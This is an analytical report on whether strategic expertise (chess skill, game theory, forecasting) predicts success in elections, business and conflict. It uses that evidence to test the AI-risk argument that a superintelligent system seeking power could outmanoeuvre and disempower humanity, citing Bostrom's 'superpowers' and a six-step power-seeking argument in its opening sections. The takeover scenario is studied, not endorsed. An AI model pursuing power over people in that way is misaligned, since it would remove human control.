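# Does formal strategic expertise predict winning in politics, business and war?

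## What is being asked, and why does it matter for AI risk?

Formal strategic expertise is skill at strategy or reasoning, as measured by games, theory, forecasting scores or tests. Chess champions have it, as do people who forecast world events unusually well or score very high on intelligence tests. So do game theorists, who use mathematics to study how to act when the outcome depends on what others do. The question is how such people fare when they compete for office, money or military victory. If skill at strategy won contests in general, we would expect physicists and chess champions to lead many countries. Most heads of government have no such record, although a few people with similar backgrounds do lead countries, such as Nicușor Dan, a mathematician with a doctorate from Paris who has been president of Romania since May 2025.

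The question matters to the argument that people could not control a machine far more intelligent than they are. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked which abilities would let such a machine take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading-group notes on the relevant chapter, lists six: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Later writers often argue by analogy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare people who hope to control a determined superintelligence to small children who hope to control an adult. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, reports similar arguments from four speakers. They argued that a vastly more intelligent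 entity could model, predict and exploit less intelligent beings, who therefore could not control it or bargain with it.

Critics cite human leaders as a counterexample. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME in January 2024, "It's not the smartest among us who are the chiefs." In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that firms and societies do not pick their leaders for intellectual capacity.

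Human careers bear on only one part of the argument for AI risk. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a leading version of that argument in six steps: (1) powerful, goal-directed AI becomes feasible; (2) people have strong incentives to build it; (3) it is much harder to build with the right goals than with wrong ones; (4) some of the resulting systems seek power over people; (5) they get enough of it to disempower humanity; and (6) that is a catastrophe. The careers of chess players and generals offer some evidence about the fifth step, in which systems that seek power get it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the assumption behind that step, that an agent with superhuman capabilities would probably succeed in pursuing power. Thorstad's paper focuses on a separate dispute, whether an AI would want power in the first place.

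### Why "the ability to achieve goals" will not do

Testing whether intelligence brings power requires the two words to mean different things, and in AI research they often do not. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, surveyed existing definitions and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks this among the definitions closest to consensus.

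When someone asked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel what intelligence was, he gave much the same answer. The other person then asked whether Donald Trump was the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) concedes that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

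If intelligence means being good at getting what you want, then "Do more intelligent people gain more power?" becomes "Do people who are better at getting what they want get more of what they want?" The answer is yes, whatever happens. If a chess champion lost an election to a rival who seemed less bright, we would have to conclude that the champion was less intelligent than everyone thought and the rival more intelligent. Since no observation could count against the claim, none can support it.

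Turner and colleagues define power in nearly the same way, as "the ability to achieve a wide range of goals", in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), a mathematical paper on when ideal agents keep their options open.

A defender of Legg and Hutter could fairly reply that their definition covers a wide range of environments. Formally, an agent's score is a weighted average of the reward it can expect across a huge set of environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The score therefore measures the agent rather than the office it holds. Stalin's career was one environment. If he had lived a thousand other lives, for example as a Swedish dentist or a medieval monk, he might have come to rule in very few of them. Power as Turner and colleagues define it is instead a property of the agent's position. In their example, a physically restrained person has little power, however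 well that person thinks.

The two ideas can be separated in principle, but nobody can rerun a politician's life a thousand times. Anyone who applies the definition to a real person has to guess that person's general ability from their one career, so using the ability to explain the career is circular.

The same slippage occurs in discussions of AI. According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom's "superpowers" count as super only if they substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. A machine with a superpower in strategizing would therefore outmanoeuvre everybody by definition, but whether excellent reasoning would give it that superpower remains open. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Bostrom moves between three meanings of intelligence: competence at nearly all human mental tasks, a single quantity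 resembling IQ, and skill at prediction and planning. The essay calls this fatal to Bostrom's case, which may be too harsh. It seems right, though, on the narrower point that skill at planning does not by itself include skill at social manipulation, so someone has to show that one leads to the other.

Other definitions avoid this circularity. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), a companion paper by Legg and Hutter, includes one definition of intelligence as "the computational part" of the ability to achieve goals and another as the best possible use of limited resources, including time. Both separate how well an agent thinks from how much it already owns. Studies of people need to make the same separation by measuring reasoning first, outside the contest, and then looking at who wins.

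### Expertise, arenas and power

Strategic expertise is "formal" here if it is measured before the election or war it is meant to predict, so that winning can't raise the score. Examples are a chess player's rating, a forecaster's score on questions that have since been resolved, and a conscript's score on a written test of cognitive ability.

This clean measure leaves out a good deal. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay about which AI abilities deserve most worry, describes "real-world strategic action" as a family of skills found in world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. It includes predicting how individuals and groups will behave, persuading, delegating, building coalitions, and gathering resources over years while the plan keeps changing. A chess rating captures very little of this, since players never have to persuade anyone to carry out a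 move. People who are good at chess may also tend to be good at building coalitions. Psychologists use the word "transfer" when skill learned in one task carries over to a different one, and how much transfer occurs is an empirical question.

The essay also shows how easily the definition can become circular again. Its author told a reader that an agent running on a laptop would count as strategically superhuman only if it also had the resources to rival the most capable groups of humans, which makes resources part of the skill.

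An arena is a real contest for office, money, territory or influence, such as an election, a takeover battle, a spectrum auction or a war. A chess tournament also has opponents and prize money, but this report uses it to measure expertise, so it can't also count as an outcome that expertise predicts.

Power here means the ability to direct other people's actions or to control resources. Thorstad observes that few versions of the AI argument discuss the meaning of power at any length, but the choice of definition affects the answer. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and, as Patel recounts, died poor. He changed the world more than most cabinet ministers have, but by this definition he had little power, because he commanded few people and little money. Someone who counts lasting influence as power will judge the physicists' record more favorably.

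### Four questions that look like one

LeCun's remark about the chiefs drew an objection from the TIME interviewer, who said that people with the urge to dominate do end up in power. LeCun answered that the interviewer surely knew a lot of incredibly smart people with no desire to be anyone's boss, and counted himself among them. By then the conversation was about two things at once, whether clever people try for power and whether they would get it if they tried. At least four questions need separating:

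- Entry: do experts go into the arena at all?
- Winning: among those who go in, do experts beat the others more often than chance would have it?
- Cause: when an expert wins, did the expertise bring about the win, or did something that came along with it, such as family money or a good school?
- Range: does a pattern found among human beings continue for a mind far more capable than any of them?

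Physicists rarely become president, mostly because few of them run. Even if those who ran won at twice the usual rate, there would still be hardly any physicist presidents, and someone who counted only presidents would wrongly conclude that physics is useless in politics.

The Romanian president's case shows how little a single success settles. Dan ran for office and won, but it is much harder to say whether mathematics helped. By 2025 he had also sat in parliament, led a party and spent more than four years as mayor of Bucharest, and any of those could account for the votes. His career also provides no evidence about range.

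The AI dispute ultimately depends on whether greater ability keeps bringing greater power far beyond the human range. Human evidence is least informative on this question. Bostrom held that a superintelligence would be to us as a human is to a mouse, not as Einstein is to the rest of us. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted by *Superintelligence 8*, asked what would follow if the relation were more like that of an elephant to a mouse. An elephant has a much larger brain than a mouse but does not control mice. Studies of politicians and executives compare people with people, so they show only how success varies with ability within the human range. Extending their results to a superintelligence takes further argument.

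### Reading the numbers

Most of the evidence is given in standard deviations and correlations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out scores are. For traits that follow a bell curve, about 16% of people score more than 1 SD above the average, about 2% more than 2 SD above, and roughly one in 740 more than 3 SD above. The Swedish army tested young men on a scale with an average of about 5 and an SD of about 2 points. In figures that Barak and Edelman reproduce, men who later became mayors had averaged 6.2, which is 0.6 SD above the mean and higher than the scores of about 73% of men.

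A correlation, written r, measures how closely two things move together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. When both things are expressed in SDs, r is also the exchange rate between them:

expected success = r × ability

Suppose ability and success in some arena correlate at r = 0.3. For a person 2 SD above the mean in ability, the best guess for success is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 SD above the mean. But people with identical ability still differ in success with an SD of √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95, which is almost as wide as the spread in the whole population. About one in four people with that much ability will therefore be less successful than average. Someone at that level has about a 7% chance of reaching the top 2% in success, three times the ordinary rate.

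| Correlation (r) | Expected success of a person 2 SD above the mean in ability | Chance of below-average success | Chance of being more than 2 SD above the mean in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 SD | 50% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 SD | 42% | 3.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 SD | 26% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 SD | 12% | 12% |

Conversely, at r = 0.3, people 2 SD above the mean in success average only 0.6 SD above it in ability. Swedish mayors' average of +0.6 SD is therefore compatible with ability helping quite a lot. Barak and Edelman reason that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about 3 SD above the mean. That would require a much higher correlation than social scientists normally find between any one trait and career success. Their figures are evidence against cognitive ability being nearly all that matters, but they don't show that it matters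 little. The way people select themselves and others into careers can shrink a real advantage further.

### What would count as evidence

Population registers are the best evidence on who enters a contest and who wins. Sweden tested its conscripts when they were young, and researchers could later link the scores to occupations and earnings. Such a register includes clever men who never ran for office and those who ran and lost, whereas a study of famous leaders would miss both. Registers are weaker evidence about cause, since high scorers also differ in schooling, family and temperament. The Swedish figures also cover only men, and the conscript test measures something quite different from a grandmaster's skill at chess.

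Experiments provide better evidence about causes. A researcher can ask experts and novices to predict the outcome of the same conflict and compare their accuracy, or assign a method of reasoning at random and see whether it helps. But experiments are less realistic, because volunteers are not risking an army and their opponents cannot change the rules, walk out or have them arrested.

Documented cases rank last as evidence. A single case can refute a universal claim, such as that mathematicians cannot win elections. A case can also suggest how an advantage might work, or why it might fail, and so give a register study something to look for. But cases cannot show how often experts win, because people write down the surprising careers, such as those of champions who became politicians and inventors who died penniless, and nobody keeps a list of the strong chess players who ran for the town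 council and lost.

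## Do chess champions win away from the board?

Chess gives researchers an unusually good measure of strategic skill. The Elo system rates players on their results against opponents of known strength, so charm and connections can't raise a rating. Strong club players are rated about 1,800, and grandmasters, who hold the game's highest title, are typically rated above 2,500. If strategic skill carries over from one contest to another, grandmasters should also do well in other contests, which is easiest to test in games with fixed rules.

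### The centipede game

Economists have often used the centipede game for this. Two players, White and Black, take turns to stop the game or pass. The pot doubles with every pass, and whoever stops takes four-fifths of it. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, used these payoffs:

| Turn | Who decides | White gets if the game stops here | Black gets if the game stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
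| 1 | White | $4 | $1 |
| 2 | Black | $2 | $8 |
| 3 | White | $16 | $4 |
| 4 | Black | $8 | $32 |
| 5 | White | $64 | $16 |
| 6 | Black | $32 | $128 |
| Nobody stops | – | $256 | $64 |

Game theorists solve the game by backward induction, which means reasoning from the last move back to the first. On turn 6 Black can stop for $128 or pass and get $64, so Black should stop. White can foresee this on turn 5, and should stop for $64 rather than pass and get $32. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to turn 1, where White can stop for $4 or pass and get $2. White should therefore stop at once, which leaves the two players with $5 between them out of a possible $320.

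Hardly anyone plays the centipede game this way. In a well-known early experiment, about 5% of first movers stopped on the first turn. But in *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) gave the game to highly ranked chess players, and 69% of first movers stopped on the first turn, including every grandmaster who moved first. Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that backward induction was "second nature to expert chess players".

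Levitt and colleagues repeated the experiment at two American tournaments in 2008 and got nearly the opposite result. Only 3.9% of first movers stopped immediately, and none of the 16 grandmasters among them did.

### Could the players solve it?

Perhaps the American players had failed to see the solution. To test this, Levitt and colleagues had the same people play Race to 100. Two players take turns adding a whole number from 1 to 9 to a running total that starts at zero, and whoever brings it to exactly 100 wins $10. The loser gets nothing, so generosity and trust don't affect how people play.

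This game can also be solved by working backward from the end. If you bring the total to 90, your opponent has to leave it somewhere from 91 to 99, and you can then reach 100. In the same way, whoever reaches 80 can get to 90, and so on down to 10. Black can therefore always win by answering each number n that White adds with 10 − n, until the total is 100.

In a second version, players could add any number from 1 to 10. The winning totals are then 11 apart (89, 78, 67 and so on down to 1), so White can always win by opening with 1.

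In 57% of the pairs, one player reached 10 in the easier version and made no mistake after that. In the harder version, only 13% of pairs had a player who did the same from the first winning total, and nearly two-thirds of the games remained unsolved until the total reached 78 or more. Both versions have the same logic, but multiples of ten are much easier to notice than 23, 34 and 45. Practice helped a little. Pairs who had already played the easier version solved the harder one by 12 about twice as often as pairs who had not. Grandmasters did somewhat better than weaker players, though the gaps were mostly small. Levitt and colleagues didn't test a comparison group of people who don't play chess, so their results can't show how much of this ability came from chess.

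The players who passed in the centipede game weren't simply bad at backward induction. Fifteen people made the right choice at every opportunity in both versions of Race to 100. Those of them who moved first in the centipede game had ten chances in total to stop on turn 1, and they passed every time.

### Why passing paid

White players who passed on turn 1 went on to earn $44.85 on average, against the $4 they would have got for stopping. The arithmetic behind this is simple. If White passes, Black either stops, leaving White with $2, or passes, in which case White can take at least $16 on the next turn. If p is the chance that Black passes, White should pass whenever

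2(1 − p) + 16p > 4,

which means whenever p is greater than one in seven. In the American sample about nine Black players in ten passed.

A modest difference in what players expect of each other could therefore produce both results. Passing loses money if nearly all opponents stop, but it earns much more than stopping at once if most of them pass. The laboratory half of the earlier study supports this explanation. Palacios-Huerta and Volij found that games reached the backward-induction outcome ten times as often when students played against chess players instead of other students.

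What players knew about their opponents and the habits of tournament chess may partly explain why one group of chess players expected cooperation and the other did not. The players in the first study knew that they were facing other chess players. Those in the American study never learned who their opponent was, though at a chess tournament they could guess. Levitt and colleagues suggest that tournament habits mattered, because players sometimes agree a draw in advance or arrange to split the prize money 60–40. One grandmaster who reached the end of the game explained, "this man is my friend. I can trust him." Differences in payoffs probably explain little, since the second team copied the first team's field design as closely as it could. None of this fully accounts for the gap between 69% and 3.9%, and the disagreement between the studies remains unresolved.

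A much larger experiment is also evidence against a general strategic gift. In *Chess Players Performance Beyond 64 Squares*, Bühren and Frank (2012) had more than 6,000 chess players play a guessing game. In the usual version, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Perfectly rational players who expect everyone else to be perfectly rational would all choose 0. Against ordinary people, 0 usually loses, and the best guess depends on how far ahead the others are thinking. Grandmasters behaved much like everyone else, even when they played only against people of about their own chess strength.

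### Are strong chess players unusually intelligent?

Champions might still do well elsewhere if chess attracted and rewarded people with high general ability. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) pooled 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found an average correlation of 0.24 between cognitive ability and chess skill. At that correlation, someone 2 SD above the average in chess skill would be about half an SD above it in cognitive ability. Numerical ability had the strongest correlation with chess skill, at 0.35, while the correlation for visuospatial ability was only 0.13.

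The link between reasoning ability and chess skill was weaker among adults (0.11) than among the young (0.32), and weaker among players with official rankings (0.14) than among those without (0.32). Burgoyne and colleagues caution against concluding that intelligence matters only for beginners, because all the adults in their data had rankings while most of the young players did not, so nobody can separate the effect of age from that of skill. The ranked players were also closer together in chess ability than players in general, which lowers the correlation.

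In the five studies that reported a full IQ, chess players averaged 120.5, roughly 1.4 SD above the general population. A champion is therefore probably bright, but we have no strong reason to think that the world's best chess player is close to being the world's most intelligent person. Treating a champion's defeat in politics as the defeat of supreme intelligence assumes a much tighter link between chess skill and intelligence than psychologists have found.

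In 2016, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled studies of chess lessons and found an average gain of about a third of a standard deviation in areas such as mathematics and reading. Many of those studies compared chess lessons with ordinary schooling rather than another new activity, so part of the gain may come from pupils' and teachers' excitement about doing something different. Angel Blanch published a critical follow-up in 2022. Other psychologists defend transfer, the idea that learning chess improves other skills, by arguing that most studies tested skills that share few mental components with chess. They may well be right, but transfer would then be narrow, and winning an election shares fewer components with chess than school arithmetic does.

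### Kasparov runs for office

Garry Kasparov became world champion in 1985, at 22, and was still the top-rated player when he retired in 2005 to oppose Vladimir Putin. In 2007 an opposition coalition chose him as its candidate for the 2008 Russian presidential election. The law required at least 500 supporters to meet and endorse him. Kasparov said that nobody in Moscow would rent his supporters a hall, and he withdrew that December. Voters never got to judge him, so the episode is poor evidence about his skill as a campaigner. But it illustrates that in politics, unlike in chess, one side can keep an opponent from competing.

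His second attempt was a more even contest. In 2014 he ran for president of FIDE, the world chess federation, against Kirsan Ilyumzhinov, a wealthy businessman who had held the post for 19 years and had earlier governed the Russian region of Kalmykia. Each national federation has one vote. Kasparov later published the estimates behind his campaign in *Garry Kasparov on the FIDE election* (2014). The table compares them with the nominations in FIDE's *Nomination for Presidential Tickets* (2014), published in May, three months before the vote.

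| Region | Federations | Votes Kasparov planned on | Nominated Kasparov | Nominated Ilyumzhinov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 54 | 35–38 | 5 | 7 |
| Africa | 40 | 20–22 | 5 | 22 |
| Asia | 48 | 23–25 | 8 | 9 |
| Americas | 34 | 7–9 | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 176 | 85–94 | 20 | 56 |

Kasparov needed 89 votes, so the plan left almost no margin even if he won all the votes he hoped for in every region. By May he could no longer reach the African target unless some federations voted against the candidate they had just nominated, which the secret ballot allowed them to do. In August FIDE (2014) announced that Ilyumzhinov had won by 110 votes to 61. If every federation that had nominated a candidate voted for him, the uncommitted federations split 54 to 41 for Ilyumzhinov, considerably closer than the overall result.

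Kasparov says his "first and most damaging" false hypothesis was that the mostly European coalition behind earlier challengers would give him about 35 votes to build on. But several large European federations preferred to wait and see. Federations also owed FIDE money, with the Spanish and Serbian federations owing tens of thousands of euros, and Kasparov says Ilyumzhinov, the incumbent, offered to forgive debts in exchange for votes. He adds that Russian embassies around the world pressed federations to vote against him.

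Kasparov made these claims just after losing badly. The Moscow Times' *Kasparov Bid Fails as Chess Federation's Boss Re-Elected* (2014) also mentions reports that embassies had contacted federations, and Ilyumzhinov's denial of any misconduct. Each camp accused the other of financial trickery, and a FIDE vice-president from Zambia accused Kasparov of using "military contacts" to pressure federations. According to The World's *A chess legend fails in his bid to become the sport’s official king*, Ilyumzhinov complained that Kasparov had mixed chess with politics.

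Kasparov lost despite substantial financial backing. One of his running mates, the American financier Rex Sinquefield, had guaranteed ten million dollars, and the campaign promised to abolish debts and fees and give away a million chess sets. Ilyumzhinov responded from the platform by offering twenty million. Kasparov thought the offer ludicrous and was astonished that delegates cheered it.

If a small federation voted for Kasparov and he lost, it would face four more years under a president to whom it owed money. It knew roughly what it would get from Ilyumzhinov. He held the office, federations owed him money, and he had 19 years of personal relationships and the backing of a state. These advantages probably counted for more than either man's promises. Kasparov had none of them, and skill at calculation could not have gained them for him by August.

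### Other grandmasters at the polls

FIDE's presidential elections are useful to study because the losers are as easy to identify as the winners. They should also favour grandmasters more than elections for almost any other office, since the voters admire chess.

Chess champions have a mixed record in elections for president of FIDE, the world chess federation. The former world champion Max Euwe won unopposed in 1970 and won again in 1974 against Narciso Rabell Mendez, a Puerto Rican civil engineer and much weaker player who had no realistic chance. Lindberg's *The Battle in Buenos Aires, 1978* describes the next election, in which two grandmasters, Fridrik Olafsson of Iceland and Svetozar Gligoric of Yugoslavia, ran against Rabell Mendez for the vacant post. The first ballot gave Rabell Mendez 31 votes, Olafsson 30 and Gligoric 29. If one Olafsson voter had chosen Gligoric instead, the two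 grandmasters would have swapped places. Gligoric dropped out, the communist countries moved as a bloc to Olafsson, and Olafsson won the second ballot 57 to 34. He gave much of the credit to Gudmundur Thorarinsson, a "shrewd politician" from Iceland who lobbied delegates at the congress for him. Four years later, Olafsson lost the office to the Filipino organiser Florencio Campomanes.

Since then the strongest chess players among the challengers have lost. Anatoly Karpov, another former world champion, lost to Ilyumzhinov in 2010, four years before Kasparov did. In 2022 the Ukrainian grandmaster Andrii Baryshpolets lost to Arkady Dvorkovich, a former deputy prime minister of Russia, by 157 votes to 16. But all three were running against a sitting president, who is hard for anyone to beat.

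By September 2026, no ticket was headed by a grandmaster any longer. All three candidates were rich businessmen, according to World Chess' *FIDE Election 2026* (2026). One of them, Jan Henric Buettner, alleged that a vote cost $40,000 in Europe and $5,000 in Africa, and said that he would not pay. He came last, with 20 votes. Timur Turlov, a billionaire, won by 110 votes to 85, and his running mate, the five-time world champion Viswanathan Anand, became deputy president. A champion's name evidently still helps a ticket, whether or not it indicates political skill.

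Grandmasters do win in chess politics. Zurab Azmaiparashvili, a Georgian grandmaster, kept the presidency of the European Chess Union in July 2026 with 35 of 53 votes (FIDE, *ECU General Assembly underway in Bucharest*, 2026). One of the two men he beat, Bachar Kouatly of France, is also a grandmaster.

### What a list of names can't tell us

The careers of Karpov and Kasparov come close to a natural experiment. They played 144 games in five world championship matches between 1984 and 1990. Kasparov won 21, Karpov won 19 and 104 were draws. Few people are so closely matched in formal strategic expertise. Karpov entered Russia's lower house of parliament in 2011 with the ruling party and kept his seat at the next two elections. Kasparov went into exile in 2013. Their chess can hardly explain the difference in their political fortunes. Karpov joined the side that controlled the elections, and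 Kasparov fought it. Joining the winning side could be called the better strategy only if both men wanted a seat in parliament, and Kasparov plainly wanted something else.

Other strong players have done very well outside chess. Dana Reizniece-Ozola, who holds the title of woman grandmaster, served as Latvia's finance minister. Kenneth Rogoff, a grandmaster, became chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. Demis Hassabis was one of the world's strongest players of his age at 13, and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. A few other strong players have become hedge-fund managers.

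We can judge whether such a list is long by comparing it with how often adults in general sit in parliament. The world's national parliaments have about 45,000 members, or roughly one for every 125,000 adults. Only around 2,000 people have ever earned the grandmaster title, so if they were no more likely than other adults to sit in parliament, we would expect to find none there. Counting only Karpov, the rate for grandmasters would be about sixty times the ordinary rate.

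That rate is poor evidence that chess produces good politicians, since it would fall to zero if one man retired. Kasparov's defeats are no better evidence that chess is useless in politics. Even with a full list of the grandmasters who ran and lost, we would need to compare grandmasters with people who were equally famous for other reasons, because fame alone may explain a lot of any success in politics. For example, Vitali Klitschko, a former heavyweight boxing champion, has been mayor of Kyiv since 2014.

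## Can game theorists predict and win real conflicts?

Game theory is closer to politics and business than chess is, because its subject is conflict of interest in general. To analyse a dispute, a game theorist lists the players, what each can do, what each knows when choosing, and how much each values every possible outcome (the payoffs). The theorist then solves for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. In practice, theorists most often go wrong before they start solving, when they try to find out the real payoffs and options, because the parties to a dispute hide them, misjudge them or change their minds.

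Suppose a hospital can offer its nurses a small raise worth $2 million or a large one worth $5 million. If the offer is small, the nurses can accept it or strike. A strike always wins the large raise, but costs the nurses s million dollars in lost pay. They will strike if

5 − s > 2,

which means if s is below 3. A hospital that knows this should offer the large raise at once when s is below 3, since a strike would cost it the same raise plus the disruption, and the small raise when s is above 3. The prediction therefore flips between s = 2.9 and s = 3.1. In a real dispute s also has to cover everything else the nurses care about, including how insulted they feel, and nobody can look that up.

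### Green's experiments

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) tested game theorists on six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. One was a strike by nurses angry that management had offered them much less than it had given intensive-care nurses and junior doctors. The others involved Dutch artists who wanted money from their government, American football players' pay, an investment decision at a steelmaker, an appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets, and a drug company's handling of the controversial drug Panalba. Participants read a description of each conflict and chose from a short list the decision they thought the parties had made.

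The game theorists worked alone and spent about 40 minutes on each conflict. Some students used only their judgement. Others acted the conflict out, a method called role-play forecasting. Each student took one part, such as union negotiator or manager, and stayed in character while the group negotiated. In the nurses' dispute, groups that had not settled within 30 minutes had to accept a mediator, as the real parties had. Each group's decision counted as its forecast.

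The 21 game theorists made 99 forecasts, and on average 37% were right across the six conflicts. Students using their own judgement were right 28% of the time, and role-playing students were right 64% of the time. Random guesses would have been right 27% of the time.

The theorists' lead over the students depended on one conflict, Panalba. The theorists forecast it correctly 84% of the time, and it accounted for 16 of their 37 correct forecasts. In that case the company's directors were not negotiating with an opponent, and they acted in their own interest, as simple economic models assume. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, recalculated the averages without Panalba. Game theorists then scored 28%, the same as chance, while students scored 27% and role-players 61%.

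Several critics thought the choice of conflicts had put game theory at a disadvantage. Paul Goodwin, and separately Ido Erev, Alvin Roth, Robert Slonim and Greg Barron, suggested that game theorists might forecast some types of conflict better than others. In response, Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, looked for studies that applied game theory to real conflicts and added three disputes of the types those studies covered. He also dropped Panalba because it involved no interaction between opposing parties.

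One of the new conflicts was a dispute over the Euphrates in 1975. Syria had dammed the river and begun to fill the reservoir, which cut the flow to Iraq, and Iraq depended almost completely on the river for water. Both countries were massing troops on the border when Saudi Arabia called them together. Participants had to predict whether Iraq would declare war, whether it would bomb the dam, or whether Syria would release more water. Syria released the water. Six of the eight game theorists predicted this, as did nine of the ten role-playing groups and about half of the students who used their judgement.

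The theorists did worse at predicting the outcome of an American takeover battle. The telephone company CenturyTel had offered to sell its mobile business to a larger rival, Alltel, which responded by trying to buy all of CenturyTel. In the end Alltel bought only the mobile business. None of the seven game theorists who made a forecast predicted this outcome, but four of the ten role-playing groups reached it.

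| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| One employee's pay grievance | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Euphrates water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
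| Nurses' strike | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The theorists did better on the three new conflicts (39%) than on the five old ones (26%), so the critics may have been partly right. But they were no more accurate over all eight than students who did not role-play. Role-playing students beat the theorists on every conflict, a result that had a 1 in 256 chance if the two methods were equally good. Theorists with less than five years' experience were right 38% of the time, compared with 29% for the more experienced ones. Those who spent longer on a forecast were no more accurate.

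These results differed from what people had expected. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and his colleague Scott Armstrong asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts, including academics, police educators and Harvard Business School alumni, how accurate each method would be. The median guess was 50% for game theorists, 40% for role-play and 30% for novices using their own judgement.

### Was the test fair to game theory?

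For the first experiment, Green emailed 558 people, and only 21 completed any of the forecasts. Most of those who gave a reason for refusing said they were too busy, but six said game theory wasn't an appropriate tool for these problems, and another four said they had too little information. One of the four complained that Green hadn't provided "sufficient information about preferences and institutions", in effect the payoffs and the rules. Green answered that everyone had received the same material, which was roughly what an adviser could collect during a dispute. That is a fair reply for a quick forecast, but a consultant with a month and access to the client would know more, and Green accepts that theorists might have collected different information if he had let them.

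The theorists may also have used little game theory. Green had five economics students rate the theorists' explanations from 0 to 10, and the average was 2.6 for evidence of game-theory knowledge and 2.2 for evidence of having applied it. Forecasts with a knowledge rating of at least 3 were right 48% of the time, compared with 33% for the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the later paper, he concedes that there is no sign that anyone built a formal model. The experiments therefore test game theorists more than game theory. They still help show how strategic experts fare in real conflicts, but a carefully built model might do better than these experts did.

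Armstrong argued that the design had, if anything, favoured the theorists. They had chosen to take part, knew that Green would publish their names, and presumably wanted game theory to do well, whereas many of the students were a captive audience in a lecture. He suggested that adults of similar age and background who knew no game theory would be a better control group. But Armstrong was not neutral, since much of the role-play data came from his own earlier research, and he had told Green, with the editor's permission, that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' concerns.

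The game theorist Gary Bolton also objected that designing a good role-play requires game theory, according to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog summary of a comment by George Wright. The designer does have to decide who the parties are and what they can do, which is half of a game theorist's job. But Green wrote some of his descriptions after talking to the people involved, which takes good interviewing more than mathematics. Wright thought game theory was of limited use for one-off conflicts. He and Fergus Bolger had reviewed 20 studies of expert judgement and found good performance in only six, in fields such as weather forecasting and bridge. They concluded that experts do well when the task falls within their professional experience and good judgement in it can be learned, and neither condition holds for a game theorist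 asked about a Dutch artists' protest.

Eight hand-picked conflicts are also a small sample. Erev, Roth and colleagues observe in a later paper that ordinary experiments are good at proving a theory false, since one well-chosen example is enough. To test whether an imperfect theory is still a useful approximation, they drew games at random. Nobody has drawn real wars and strikes at random, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Green did check whether he had picked conflicts that were especially hard for theorists. Role-play reduced their errors by about the same proportion in the four conflicts they found easiest as in the four they found hardest.

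In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) replied to the first round of critics that none of their concerns threatened his main conclusion. Against the defence that game theory has uses other than forecasting, such as suggesting strategies, he argued that these may be ill founded too if it doesn't forecast well. This goes too far, because a checklist can help a negotiator notice a neglected option without predicting anything. More usefully, he invited believers in game theory to repeat the study themselves.

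A role-play forecast combines the work of several people, so it may seem fairer to compare it with the pooled answers of several game theorists than with one theorist's answer. The role-players were still more accurate on that comparison. Green found that the theorists' most popular answer was right in three of the eight conflicts, while the role-players' most popular answer was right in seven.

Game theorists resemble other experts in this respect. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, by Green and Armstrong, compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices, again for eight real conflicts. The experts were right 32% of the time and undergraduates 29%, according to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*. Management Issues quotes the two researchers as explaining that parties in conflict "often act and react many times", and change as they do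 so. People find it hard to follow such a sequence in their heads, however much they know, whereas a role-play makes the participants go through it.

### A game theorist who claims 90%

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, reports much higher figures. He builds formal models, which Green's theorists apparently did not, and puts most of the effort into the inputs. He asks specialists on the country or company who has a stake in the decision. The specialists then estimate numbers for each party's position on a scale of possible outcomes, its influence, and how much it cares about the issue (its salience). A computer then simulates rounds of bargaining in which the parties threaten, persuade and make deals.

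His best-known success is a 1984 article about who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran. It named Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, and when Khomeini died five years later, Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani became president. One of his failed predictions was that Congress would pass President Clinton's health-care reform in some form. He has blamed the error on a powerful congressman's legal troubles, which his model could not have predicted.

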